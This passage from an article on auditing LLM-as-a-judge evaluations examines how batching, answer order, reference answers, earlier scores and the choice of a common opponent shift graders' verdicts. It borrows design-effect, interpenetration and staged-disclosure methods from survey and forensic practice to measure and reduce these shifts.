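| Change to the batch | Order of the others | Item's slot | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the others around the item | New | Same | Same |
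| Reorder the whole batch | New | New | Same |
| Give the item new neighbours | New | Same | New |
| Draw a new random batch | New | New | New |

Reordering a batch changes an answer's slot but keeps the same neighbours, while drawing a new batch changes both, so the extra disagreement from a new batch measures the effect of different neighbours. Similarly, comparing a new batch with one that changes the neighbours but keeps the answer's slot fixed measures the effect of the slot.

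Order mattered most, accounting for 42–69% of the difference between two random batches on an estimated scale of underlying scores, depending on the model and task. The slot accounted for 9–32%, and the neighbours themselves accounted for 11–22% in a later, more precise experiment. Some of the remaining difference came from combinations of slot and neighbours. Decisions were steadiest in the first slot, which the model marks before it has written any other verdicts. There, 4.0% of decisions changed when the other items were reordered, compared with 10–12% in the other slots that the researchers checked.

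That suggests neighbouring answers could influence a verdict in two ways, through their text and through the verdicts the model has already given them. To test each separately, Xie and Alanwar let the model grade a batch and stopped it just before its verdict on a chosen item. They then replaced part of the model's context with material from another batch and recorded its probabilities for that verdict.

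Replacing only the earlier verdicts changed 7–23% of decisions on the two harder tasks. Replacing only the neighbours' texts changed 9–26%, and replacing both changed 9–22%. If the verdicts and texts affected decisions independently, replacing both should usually have had a larger effect than replacing either alone. Part of the effect of the single replacements may therefore come from pairing verdicts with the wrong texts. Such mismatches did tend to make the model less certain.

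The content of the earlier verdicts also mattered. Lowering all of them by one level changed 8% to 54% of decisions. An early mistake in a batch can therefore affect later items, much like a run of earlier verdicts in a long conversation.

These experiments count changes in marks but don't show whether an item's mark moves towards its neighbours' marks or away from them (contrast). Xie and Alanwar cite a 2024 experiment by Nuo Chen and co-workers that found contrast when models judged the relevance of documents after seeing relevant or irrelevant ones. But the effect may differ between models. In an earlier study by Xie and Alanwar, Gemma 4 E4B flagged 58% of comments about race when it graded them one at a time and 35% in batches, while GLM-4 9B flagged more of the same comments in batches.

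### Why voting removes so little

An evaluator could grade each batch in several orders and take the majority verdict for each item. Xie and Alanwar did this for two random divisions of the items into batches and counted how many verdicts still differed between the two.

| Orders per batch | Flips that remained |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 71–76% |
| 5 | 60–69% |
| 9 | 52–60% |

Taking a majority vote over nine orders requires nine times as much grading as using one order, and it left more than half of the flips. This is partly because reordering keeps the same neighbours, so their influence is the same in every vote, but that explains only a small part of the result. Xie and Alanwar's fitted statistical model predicts that nine votes would leave 42–45% of the flips even if the choice of neighbours made no difference. Close calls need many votes to settle. If an item passes in 55% of contexts,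 the majority of nine votes will still fail it 38% of the time.

Drawing new batches for each vote also varies the neighbours, but the majority verdict can still differ from single-item grading. Verdicts from a single random batch differed from single-item verdicts on 10.9–19.8% of decisions, and majority verdicts over fifteen random batches still differed on 8.4–17.8%. Batching therefore adds more than noise, because for many items the model's usual verdict in a batch differs from its verdict on the item alone.

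Grading an item alone doesn't necessarily give the right verdict. When the single-item verdict differed from the majority verdict across batches, the majority verdict matched the human label more often in four of the ten model-task pairings. Another advantage of single-item grading is that an answer's mark can't depend on which other answers the evaluator collected.

It can also be cheap. Many providers store the start of a prompt and charge less when the next request repeats it. Suppose that the instructions take 2,000 tokens, each answer takes 100, and repeated text costs a tenth of the usual price:

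| Method | Cost per answer, in full-price input tokens |
|---|---|
| One answer per prompt | 2,100 |
| One answer per prompt, stored instructions | 300 |
| Batches of 25 | 180 |
| Batches of 25, stored instructions | 108 |

Storing the instructions saves 94% as much as ordinary batching would. It works only if the shared text comes before the answer and meets a minimum length, which is 512 to 4,096 tokens for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

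### A better score with more mistakes

All the main results in *Judged in Company* come from small or mid-sized open models. Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026) tested a larger open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a commercial one, GPT-5 mini, in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*. The models decided which studies belonged in each of five literature reviews, first one study at a time and then in batches of 20.

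Batching changed 5.6–26.7% of Llama's decisions and 1.3–14.0% of GPT-5 mini's, depending on the review. When the prompt contained a single study, adding a sentence about how many studies were relevant changed 0.9–2.3% of Llama's decisions and 0.5–6.3% of GPT-5 mini's.

In one review, only 71 of 2,048 studies were relevant. Batching raised Llama's F2 score, which penalises missed studies more than false alarms, from 0.37 to 0.46. Yet of the 114 decisions that changed, only 29 were corrections, all of them relevant studies that Llama had previously missed. The other 85 were new mistakes, with 13 relevant studies lost and 72 irrelevant ones let in. The score still rose because F2 gave more weight to the net gain of 16 relevant studies than to the 72 false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious a false alarm is, which an evaluator can't tell from the score alone.

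Batching raised the share of studies Llama included by 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points in the four reviews where fewer than a fifth were relevant, and lowered it by 25.3 points in the review where 53% were relevant. Hida and colleagues suggest that the model may tend to include a middling share of each batch, though they had only one balanced review and GPT-5 mini showed no such pattern in the other reviews.

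If graders do this, the way an evaluator fills the batches affects the results. When one batch holds only a strong system's answers and another only a weak system's, a drift towards the middle would lower the strong system's pass rate and raise the weak one's, making the two look more alike than they are.

### Batches as interviewers

Survey researchers have long dealt with a similar problem. An interviewer who reads a question in a leading tone or interprets vague answers generously may skew every answer they collect. Those answers then resemble each other more than they should, so 1,000 interviews carry less information than 1,000 independent answers would.

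The *design effect* measures the loss. It is the factor by which the variance of an average grows,

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the number of interviews per interviewer and *ρ* is the correlation between answers given to the same interviewer. *The anchoring method* (2022), a survey statistics paper whose title refers to an estimation technique and not to the bias, gives 35 interviews and a correlation of 0.03 as typical. These values double the variance, so a small correlation can do a lot of damage when each interviewer has a heavy workload.

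The correlation depends on the question. *Estimation of the Correlated Component of Response Variance for Categorical Variables* (Stokes and Mulry-Liggan, 1985) puts it near zero for most demographic questions, below about 0.04 for factual ones and as high as 0.1 for controversial ones. According to *Interviewer effects on abortion reporting*, most values in face-to-face surveys are below 0.02.

A grading batch can work in the same way. If the first few items in a prompt make the grader strict, all the items after them may get lower marks. Take 2,000 items in batches of 25, and borrow a correlation of 0.02 from surveys for illustration:

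design effect = 1 + 24 × 0.02 = 1.48.

The 2,000 items then carry about as much information as 2,000 / 1.48 ≈ 1,350 independent ones. For a pass rate of 60%, the 95% margin of error is 2.6 points, compared with the 2.1 points an analyst would report if they ignored the batches.

This mistake is common in survey research too. *The anchoring method* describes a large telephone survey of Americans' health in which interviewer effects increased the variance of some state estimates tenfold or more. More than 1,000 papers have used the data, and a review found no sign that many of them accounted for these effects.

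A grader can have a high flip rate and a small design effect. If a batch raises some marks and lowers others at random, many verdicts change but the marks in the batch don't become more alike. Marks in the same batch can even be negatively correlated. A grader that passed about 15 answers in every batch of 25, whatever their quality, would produce batch pass rates that vary less than they would by chance. The formula would give a design effect below 1, and the average would look unusually precise even though the individual marks were poor. Auditors therefore need the flip rate as well as the design effect.

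### Assigning items to batches at random

To estimate an interviewer's influence, researchers have to separate it from differences between the people interviewed. If one interviewer covers a rich district and another a poor one, their results will differ even if neither interviewer influences the answers. In 1946, the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced the solution of dividing the sample at random and giving each part to one interviewer. Survey researchers call this *interpenetration*, and they also use it for the clerks who code answers.

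It is expensive in face-to-face surveys, where interviewers would have to travel across each other's areas, so researchers often limit it to pairs of interviewers who work near each other. *Separating Interviewer and Sampling-Point Effects* describes a national survey on fear of crime that used it to separate interviewer effects from neighbourhood effects. The median design effect was 2.0, and most of it came from the interviewers.

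With model graders, random assignment takes only a line of code. The auditor shuffles the answers from all systems and questions together before dividing them into batches, so that batching favours no system in the long run. Grading in the order of the data file could favour one, because such files usually group answers by system, topic or difficulty.

Random batches also make the design effect easy to estimate. For pass-or-fail verdicts with an overall pass rate *p*,

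design effect ≈ *m* × (variance of the batch pass rates) / [*p*(1 − *p*)].

With a pass rate of 60% and 25 items per batch, chance alone gives the batch pass rates a standard deviation of 9.8 points. A standard deviation of 11.9 points would indicate a design effect of about 1.48. With 80 batches and no batch effect, the estimated design effect would fall between about 0.7 and 1.3 in 95% of cases, so chance would be unlikely to produce 1.48. With 20 batches, the range is about 0.5 to 1.7, which is too wide to detect an effect of this size.

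An evaluator comparing two systems can limit the effect of batching on the comparison by filling half of every batch with answers from each system. If a batch makes the grader stricter with everything in it, both systems lose about the same amount and the difference between their scores hardly changes. It is safest to put two answers to the same question in separate batches, since the grader might compare them instead of scoring each one on its own.

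Assigning answers to batches at random protects comparisons between systems, but an individual verdict can still depend on which other answers share the prompt. This matters when the evaluation will decide which outputs to remove or which student passes. Grading the items a second time in new random batches shows how many verdicts depend on the batch.

### When two answers swap places

In a pairwise comparison, each answer is context for the other. The simplest test is to show the grader the same pair twice with the positions reversed. A grader that judges only quality will choose the same answer both times.

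Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) ran this test in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead graders. The smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, changed 32.0% of its verdicts. Four versions of MiniMax M2, a much stronger model, changed 11.7–14.7%, with the newest at 14.7%. Across eight graders, the more accurate ones changed fewer verdicts (correlation −0.96). Ordinary pairs may be easier to grade, and some of these changes may be noise, because the test had no baseline of repeated calls in the same order.

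How much this distorts a comparison depends on whether the changes favour one position. Let *a* be the share of pairs where the grader picks the first answer in both orders, and *b* the share where it picks the second. The flip rate is *a* + *b*. If system X always comes first, its win rate is

(*a* − *b*) / 2

higher than the average over both orders. With a flip rate of 14.7%, always putting X first could add as much as 7.35 points to its win rate, or nothing at all if *a* and *b* are equal. A random order for each pair removes this advantage on average. Using both orders and counting a split verdict as a tie removes it for every pair, at twice the cost.

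Repeating a comparison in one order does not replace running it in both orders. On LLMBar, the errors of repeated calls to the Qwen3 models had a correlation of at least 0.94, and a majority vote of five raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o mini favoured the first answer in 21 of 29 closely matched pairs, and GPT-4.1 mini in 17. These figures are hard to interpret because the experiment shuffled the order on every call, yet the verdicts on a typical pair were nearly unanimous. If the tally counted wins for the same answer wherever it appeared, the 21 pairs don't measure a preference for a position. If it counted wins for whichever answer was shown first, content must have had almost no effect on the verdicts for most pairs. Grading each pair in both orders and counting how often the preferred answer changes avoids this ambiguity.

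### The choice of a common opponent

Comparing every system with every other one requires a number of comparisons that grows quickly, and 22 systems already make 231 pairs. Popular benchmarks such as Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval instead compare each system with a single model and rank the systems by how often they beat it. In papers on this practice, "anchor" means this common opponent, which is a different sense from the one in *anchoring*.

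In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of opponent matters. Five graders compared all 231 pairs of models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, which produced a full ranking for each grader. The researchers then rebuilt the ranking 22 times, each time using only the comparisons with one model. The table shows four of these opponents, with DeepSeek-V3 as the grader.

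| Common opponent | Rank correlation with the full ranking | Pairs of models in the opposite order, out of 231 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 5 |
| o3 mini | 0.948 | 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 20 |
| o3 | 0.818 | 21 |

Models from the middle of the ranking made the best opponents. The strongest model, o3, was the worst, and weak models such as Llama 4 Maverick were also poor. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts couldn't be used to tell which of the others was better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that two randomly chosen models had different results against o3 on a random prompt only 45% of the time, compared with 61% against o3 mini.

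This increases the number of prompts an evaluation needs. If one model does better than another on 55% of the prompts where their results differ, detecting this with 80% probability takes 617 such prompts. Getting that many requires 1,012 prompts in total with o3 mini as the opponent and 1,372 with o3, both more than Arena-Hard v2.0 has.

Adding prompts may not fully make up for a poorly chosen opponent. With most opponents, the ranking agreed better with human preferences as the number of prompts grew, and by about 600 prompts the average opponent did nearly as well as the full set of comparisons. With o3 as the opponent, agreement stayed well below that level. Ranking systems by their wins against o3 rewards those that sometimes produce an exceptional answer, even if they aren't usually better than the other systems.

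Across the five graders, switching from the best opponent to the worst lowered the rank correlation with human preferences by 0.18 to 0.31. Switching from the best grader to the worst, with all pairs compared, lowered it by 0.18. Evaluators usually put far more thought into choosing the grader than the opponent. But even the rankings based on all pairs had correlations of only 0.33 to 0.51 with the human ranking, so a good opponent mainly helps to reproduce the grader's full ranking, including its mistakes.

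Whether a model is middling depends on the systems under test, so strong systems need a strong opponent. A small trial is enough to find one. With ten prompts and at least three systems, Don-Yehiya and colleagues could predict fairly well how often each opponent would separate the systems, and could reliably identify the worst choices. With only three systems, comparing every pair takes no more comparisons than comparing each one with an outside opponent.

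Win rates against different opponents aren't comparable, so an evaluator who replaces the common opponent partway through a project has to compare the systems already evaluated with the new opponent.

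## When a shift in grades changes the conclusion

Once an audit has measured how far each piece of context moves the marks, the next step is to work out whether the evaluation's result would have been different without that context. The size of the shift isn't enough to determine this, since a shift of 0.1 marks may reverse one comparison between two systems while a shift of 0.4 leaves another unchanged.

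### The arithmetic of a biased comparison

For two systems A and B,

observed difference = true difference + (context effect on B − context effect on A).

The "true" difference is the one that the same grader would report without the unwanted context. It may still be wrong for other reasons.

Suppose that B is truly 0.20 better than A on a scale from 0 to 5. Some of B's answers are revisions, and the grader sees a low earlier score beside each of them, while all of A's answers are first attempts. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's marks fell by an average of 0.41 when the prompt contained a revision note, an attempt number and a low earlier score. If the same fall applies here, the result depends on how many of B's answers are revisions:

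| Share of B's answers that are revisions | Context effect on B's average | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | B is 0.20 better |
| 30% | −0.12 | B is 0.08 better |
| 49% | −0.20 | No difference |
| 100% | −0.41 | B is 0.21 worse |

If all of A's answers are revisions too, the effects cancel only if the old score lowers both systems' averages by the same amount. If it lowers both by 0.41, B again comes out 0.20 better, though both averages are too low. If it lowers B's by 0.41 and A's by 0.15, B looks 0.06 worse, even though the evaluator has treated the two alike.

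Context distorts a comparison least when it appears at random. If every answer from either system has a 30% chance of being graded with an old score in context, both averages fall by about 0.12 and the expected difference stays at 0.20. With 400 answers per system, this randomness adds a standard error of only about 0.013 marks to the difference. It adds more if the context is clustered, such as when a whole batch shares it.

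In the experiments in *Stability vs. Manipulability (2026)*, someone challenges the grader's verdict. When the challenges always went against the baseline answer, 6 of 8 entries in a ranking changed position. When the challenges were counterbalanced, the pooled ranking of six systems stayed the same, although the rankings under particular kinds of challenge shifted a little. The contrast is only suggestive because the two rankings didn't contain the same entries.

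Grading the answers again without the old scores is usually safer than subtracting an estimate of the bias. For GPT-4.1, the 95% interval for the fall runs from 0.36 to 0.46, so the corrected difference in the last row of the table would lie between 0.15 and 0.25 in B's favour. But for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average fall was 0.71, with an interval from 0.25 to 1.14. B would then appear 0.51 worse, and the correction could leave it anywhere from 0.26 worse to 0.63 better. Both intervals also come from 20 texts that aren't the evaluator's own.

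### Keeping quality out of the estimate

The arithmetic works only if the estimated context effect doesn't include real differences in quality. It is easy to include them by mistake, as *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows for graders that favour models from their own family. The researchers had Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi models compare answers from all four families, then calculated the average share of comparisons each family won, counting a split verdict as half a win.

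Awuni and colleagues tested whether graders favour their own model family by holding the answers fixed and changing the grader. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of the time with the Qwen grader and 54.4% with the other three. Yi's won 49.7% with the Yi grader and 42.1% with the others, so the advantage was 7.6 points in both cases. Comparing the wins each grader gave its own family with those it gave the others would instead put the advantage at 16.0 points for Qwen and −0.4 for Yi. Those figures also reflect answer quality, because Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four families' and Yi's the weakest.

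An auditor who compares the marks of revised answers with those of first attempts makes the same mistake, because the revised answers may actually be better or worse. To isolate the effect of the old score, the auditor has to compare marks for the same answers when the grader sees that score and when it doesn't.

### Small shifts near a pass mark

A small shift on the marking scale can change many pass-or-fail decisions. Suppose that marks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8, and that a piece of context lowers all of them by 0.2. If half the answers passed before, about 40% pass now. If 95% passed before, about 92% pass now. The pass rate falls further in the first case because more answers were close to the pass mark.

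Context can also change decisions without moving the average, by raising some marks and lowering others. The threshold model of Xie and Alanwar gives the share of verdicts that then flip. Let *v* be the share of the variation in scores that comes from the context. If half the answers pass,

flip rate = arccos(1 − *v*) / π,

with the angle in radians. This is the source of the earlier figures of 4.5% for a share of 1% and 14.4% for a share of 10%.

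A 1% share of the variance produces a flip rate of 4.5% because variance is a squared quantity. The context's standard deviation is therefore one tenth that of the scores. An answer's scores in two such contexts differ by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, and a strip that wide at the peak of the bell curve contains about 4.5% of the answers. For small shares, the flip rate grows with the square root of *v*, so halving it requires cutting *v* to a quarter of its value.

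The formula rests on several assumptions:

- The grader passes every answer whose hidden score is above a fixed threshold.
- The scores in the two contexts jointly follow a bell curve.
- The context adds the same amount of variation to every answer and leaves the overall pass rate unchanged.
- The threshold is at the median. With a 90% pass rate, the two flip rates fall to about 2% and 6%.

Xie and Alanwar's model predicted most of the patterns in their batching data to within a point. It slightly underestimated the number of answers whose verdict changed at least once over fifteen batches, which suggests that context affects some answers more than others. An auditor can use the formula for a rough estimate, but should count the actual flips.

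Sunkavalli's essay study shows that a consistent shift in grades can change many pass/fail decisions. Amazon's Nova Lite scored Portuguese essays an average of 148 points lower than people did on a 1,000-point scale. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed with human markers but failed with Nova Lite. Correcting for the average gap, which Sunkavalli estimated from 100 human-scored essays, cut these false fails to 10%, but 16% of the essays now passed when they should have failed. Removing the average shift makes the pass rate more accurate but leaves many individual decisions wrong.

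### Changes in the ranking

Context can change which answer to a prompt ranks first. This matters when software keeps only the best of several answers. Xu and colleagues ranked four answers per prompt, once by their scores with the score levels in the usual order and once by their average scores over ten balanced orders. The top answer changed on 15–41% of prompts, depending on the grader and dataset. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no overall preference for a position, it changed on 21–38%.

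Ties may explain part of this. Repeated grading in the usual order mostly gave the same whole number, so two of the four answers could easily share the top grade. Averages over different orders are often fractions, which break such ties. There was also no noise baseline, so it is unclear how often ten harmless rewordings would have changed the winner.

A ranking of systems is steadier than the individual grades because it averages over many prompts. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts three times, changing nothing between runs. The overall scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on an average of 21.2% of prompts from one run to another. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes nearly cancelled out.

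Cancelling can also hide the effect of a change in the instructions. When Yorke told the grader to put accuracy first, the overall score moved by only 0.5 points, but 26.9% of outcomes changed, 6.7 points more than reruns alone would explain. Asking for the verdict without reasoning, and dropping some other instructions at the same time, lowered the score by 4.1 points. The main change there was in ties, which rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of prompts.

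Even a one-point shift can change a model's rank on a leaderboard where scores are close. In Yorke's three identical runs, the same model ranked 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28, because several neighbouring models were within about two points of it.

How much a ranking changes depends heavily on how close the systems are. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge (2026)*, one grader marked four systems' answers to reading questions using five paraphrases of the same instructions. Systems changed rank in 43.3% of the comparisons between paraphrases, and one system ranked anywhere from first to fourth. In *CyclicJudge (2026)*, by contrast, only the weakest grader put a different model first on the MindEval benchmark.

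### Yardsticks for the size of an effect

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured how finely a leaderboard can separate systems. Four graders each ranked ten models, with ten identical runs. Depending on the grader and benchmark, 2 to 7 of the 9 pairs of neighbouring models were too close to tell apart, mainly because the number of prompts was limited. A perfectly consistent grader would have left nearly as many pairs unresolved. A context effect much smaller than this uncertainty is unlikely to overturn a well-supported ranking. But adding prompts reduces the uncertainty without reducing systematic bias, so an effect too small to matter in a small evaluation may change the ranking in a larger one.

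Gaps between neighbouring models on public leaderboards are small. Awuni and colleagues found a median gap of 1.09 points in win rate among the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0 in May 2026. Their graders favoured their own model family by an average of 6.7 points, which is larger than eight of the nine gaps. The bias therefore isn't small compared with the differences people read into such a table, but the two figures measure different things, so this doesn't mean that favouritism would reorder AlpacaEval.

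A shift in grades can also be compared with the differences between graders. In Sunkavalli's study, the strictest and most lenient of twelve models were 219 points apart on the 1,000-point scale, or 22% of the range. All twelve correlated about equally well with human scores (0.47 to 0.56), so choosing a grader by correlation wouldn't have revealed the difference. On the English essays, the spread between models was 15–33% of the range, while two trained people differed by about 1%.

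Switching to a new version of a grader also changed the marks. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6 lowered them by 133 points, and replacing Nova Lite with Nova 2 Lite raised them by 125. The other three replacements changed them by 19 to 71 points. The 0.41-point fall in the revision example is about 8% of its scale, equivalent to 82 points out of 1,000. A hidden change of grader could therefore distort results more than an old score in the prompt.

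Sunkavalli found no significant reversal when adjusting a leaderboard for severity, but that leaderboard ranked the graders by their agreement with people, not the systems under test. The largest reversal was 0.029 on the agreement scale, but the test could detect only reversals larger than about 0.11. The result therefore doesn't rule out that severity could change a ranking of systems.

Severity cancels out of a comparison only if the grader is equally strict with every system. On two of the four English essay sets, the models were harsher on good essays than on weak ones, which would shrink the gap between a strong system and a weak one. On another set, they were harsher on the weak essays.

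### The main effects side by side

| Change | Grader and task | Measure | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a reference answer labelled 5 (Li and colleagues) | GPT-4o, general tasks | Scores that changed | About 46% | No repeated run |
| Balance the order of the score levels (Xu and colleagues) | Six open models, chat answers and summaries | Prompts with a new top answer | 15–41% | None |
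| Put accuracy first in the instructions (Yorke) | GPT-4.1, coding and mathematics | Wins, ties and losses that changed | 26.9% | 20.2% for unchanged reruns |
| Add a revision note and a low earlier score (Kapetanovic and colleagues) | GPT-4.1, 20 texts | Average mark, 0 to 5 | −0.41 | Same texts without the note |
| Change three past decisions from "deny" to "approve" (Yao and colleagues) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, fictional policies | Approval rate | +53.7 points | Same cases marked "deny" |
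| Draw a new random batch (Xie and Alanwar) | Five small models, harmful comments and short answers | Decisions that changed | 11–22% | 4–8% for trivial edits |
| Swap two answers (Yang and colleagues) | Newest MiniMax M2, misleading pairs | Verdicts that changed | 14.7% | No repeated run |
| Replace the grader with a newer version (Sunkavalli) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, essays | Average mark, 0 to 1,000 | −133 | Same essays, older version |

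Ranking these effects by the size of the number would be wrong, because some rows give flip rates and others give net shifts. The 46% for reference answers includes corrections and changes that wouldn't cross a pass mark. The 53.7-point figure compares two extremes on deliberately difficult requests.

The batching and accuracy-first rows are easier to compare with each other, because both have a baseline. The excess over baseline is 6.5 to 13.3 points for new batches and 6.7 points for the accuracy-first instructions. But one study counted two possible outcomes and the other three, and one baseline was a trivial edit while the other was an unchanged rerun. The two average shifts in marks are about 8% and 13% of their scales, but graders rarely use the whole scale, so a shift of 8% may be large compared with the differences between real answers.

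No row can stand in for a measurement on the evaluator's own answers. The table is more useful for deciding what to test first.

### Setting a tolerance before the audit

A tolerance is the largest context effect that the evaluator is willing to ignore. The evaluator should base it on the decision that the evaluation will inform, and should write it down before seeing any results, to avoid the temptation to call an inconvenient effect small.

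An audit may need to limit one or more of three measures, depending on how people will use the grades. If they are choosing between two systems, the relevant measure is the difference between the context effects on the two. If a system has to reach a pass mark, it is the shift in that system's own average or pass rate. If each verdict has consequences, such as removing a comment, it is the flip rate above the noise baseline.

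Suppose a company will replace system A with system B if B is at least 0.20 marks better. It might accept a bias of up to 0.10 marks between them. That limit must apply to the combined effect of all the unwanted context, because five fields that each add 0.05 in the same direction would exceed it. The auditor can check the total by removing all five fields at once, and test them separately only if the total is too large.

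A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that an effect is within the tolerance. An interval from −0.30 to +0.05 includes zero, but it also includes biases three times the limit. To pass, the whole interval should lie between −0.10 and +0.10. If *s* is the standard deviation of the change in an answer's mark and *t* is the tolerance, the number of answers needed from each system is roughly

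*n* = 2 × (3.24 × *s* / *t*)².

This number of answers gives an 80% chance that the 95% interval falls inside the limits when the true bias is zero. With *s* at 0.6 and *t* at 0.10, it is about 760 per system. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number, so an evaluator who can't grade that many answers has to accept a looser limit or remove the context.

The same reasoning applies when checking whether a grader has changed. In Sunkavalli's data, scoring 20 essays with both versions detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays. If 19 points wouldn't alter any decision, the 20-essay check is enough.

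The plan should also fix the baseline and the exact formula. Yorke's change to verdicts without reasoning exceeded the noise by 20.5, 28.2 or 36.0 points, depending on whether the baseline was reruns of the original prompt, the average for both prompts or reruns of the new prompt. Xie and Alanwar set a criterion in advance for the influence of neighbouring items. Their results met it as written, but the formula gave too much weight to the first item in each batch. With the weights corrected, the results passed or failed depending on which items they used for the estimate.

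Yorke recommends choosing a few plausible alternative prompts in advance, running each twice, and reporting how much the total and the individual outcomes change. If the conclusion holds under every prompt, the choice of prompt probably didn't produce it.

Finally, the evaluator should decide what to do if an effect exceeds the tolerance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift (2026)* proposes testing a new version of a grader on a fixed set of answers before using it. If the new version can no longer tell good answers from bad, the evaluator doesn't use it. If it ranks the answers differently, the old answers need new scores. A simple correction to the scores is enough only if the whole scale has moved up or down and the order has stayed the same.

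## Which survey practices to adopt

When context shifts the grades by more than the tolerance, the simplest fix is to remove that context from the prompt. The table lists the fixes in the order to try them. The early ones take little work and can remove an effect completely, while calibration needs human scores and corrects only part of the error. Monitoring comes last because it protects a pipeline that already works.

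| Repair | Practice it comes from | Assumption | Does it hold for models? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omit the field | Withholding information that the task doesn't need | The grader can do the job without it | Usually for old scores, dates and system names, less often for reference answers | None |
| Use a separate call | Asking different people, or the same people on another day | Nothing carries over | Yes, if each call starts a new conversation | Repeated instructions, which many providers discount |
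| Randomise what must stay | Shuffling questions and answer options | Effects balance out over many items | Yes for averages, no for single verdicts | Almost none for one random order |
| Reveal context in stages | Asking unprompted questions before prompted ones | The first judgment is worth having and survives the reveal | Partly | About two calls per answer |
| Calibrate | Correcting for people's habits in using a rating scale | The grader's error is about the same for every answer | Partly | 30–100 human-scored answers |
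| Monitor | Running an old and a new questionnaire side by side | The test answers resemble current ones | Yes, if the evaluator keeps them up to date | 20–100 gradings per check |

### Omit, separate, randomise

In most revision loops, the evaluator can leave the attempt number and the old score out of the prompt, as Kapetanovic and colleagues did in their baseline. The evaluator should then read a finished prompt, because other text in it may still reveal this information, for example an answer that begins "Here is my revised version".

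Crime laboratories have argued for years about whether to withhold case details from examiners. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. Some laboratories now keep such details from examiners. The usual objection, according to *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, is that context makes decisions more accurate. Bill Thompson replies that irrelevant information can lower the amount of evidence an examiner requires before declaring a match, and his statistical model shows that this can greatly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. Seeing an earlier failing grade may similarly reduce the number of faults a grader needs to find before it fails an answer.

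If the pipeline needs both pieces of information but the grader doesn't need them together, separate calls are the next choice. They suit unrelated answers and usually separate criteria. Randomisation is for material that has to share a prompt, such as two rival answers or the levels of a rubric, where three random orders capture most of the benefit. The evaluator should log the order used in every call, because nobody can estimate the order's effect later without that record.

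A warning to ignore the context isn't on the list because its results varied too much from task to task.

### Staged disclosure

Evaluators can't remove some context, such as a reference answer, because the grader needs it. They can instead use staged disclosure, which means recording a grade before showing the grader the material that might sway it. Market researchers do something similar when they ask people which brands they can name before showing them a list.

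Forensic scientists have a stricter version called *linear sequential unmasking*. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. An official inquiry attributed the error partly to circular reasoning, in which examiners worked backwards from Mayfield's prints to the one from Madrid. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI laboratory later emphasized a linear approach partly in response to that finding.

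Under linear sequential unmasking, examiners describe the trace from the crime scene before they see the suspect's prints. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that the procedure also limits later changes and requires examiners to document each one. An expanded version, described in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, also orders the rest of the information, starting with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant.

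A grading pipeline could follow the same steps, with a new call for each stage:

| Stage | The grader sees | The software records |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Blind | Question, answer and rubric | The grade and the passages that support it |
| 2. Reference | The same, plus the reference answer and the blind grade | The new grade and the reason for any change |
| 3. Earlier verdict, only if the grader has to settle a disagreement | The same, plus the earlier verdict and its reasons | The final grade and the reason for any change |

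Suppose a grader passes two replies to the password question before seeing the reference answer, which names Argon2 and bcrypt and includes a salt. One reply recommends scrypt with a salt, and the other recommends hashing without a salt. After reading the reference, the grader fails the first because the reference doesn't mention scrypt, and the second because the reply leaves out the salt. Only the second reply is faulty. The evaluator can therefore decide in advance to accept a changed grade if the stated reason identifies an error or omission in the answer, and to have a person review every other change.

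Stated reasons can be misleading, so an expert should also check a sample of the changes that stand. If 40 grades out of 400 change after the grader sees the reference, and the expert finds 28 corrections and 12 new mistakes, the reference has improved accuracy by 4 percentage points. Some grades may change only because the item was graded a second time. Running stage 2 on a sample without the reference shows how many grades change for this reason.

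A human examiner remembers their first conclusion, but a model can grade again in a new call that leaves out the blind grade, so the blind grade can't anchor the second one. Software can then compare the two grades and prompt the model for a reason only where they differ. The drawback is that the model would be explaining a change it made without seeing the first grade.

### Should the grader decide from its notes alone?

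Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested a related protocol called Proof-Before-Preference. To compare two summaries, the grader first writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with supporting quotations. It can't edit these notes later. It then scores both summaries using only the notes, and the total decides the winner.

Five small open models compared pairs of summaries, mostly paraphrases of equal quality. In one test, the models judged each pair twice, first with false labels showing who wrote which summary, then with correct ones. With a simple prompt, the models changed 76–85% of their verdicts. A prompt that listed the four criteria did no better, at 76–82%. With Proof-Before-Preference, they changed only 5–22%.

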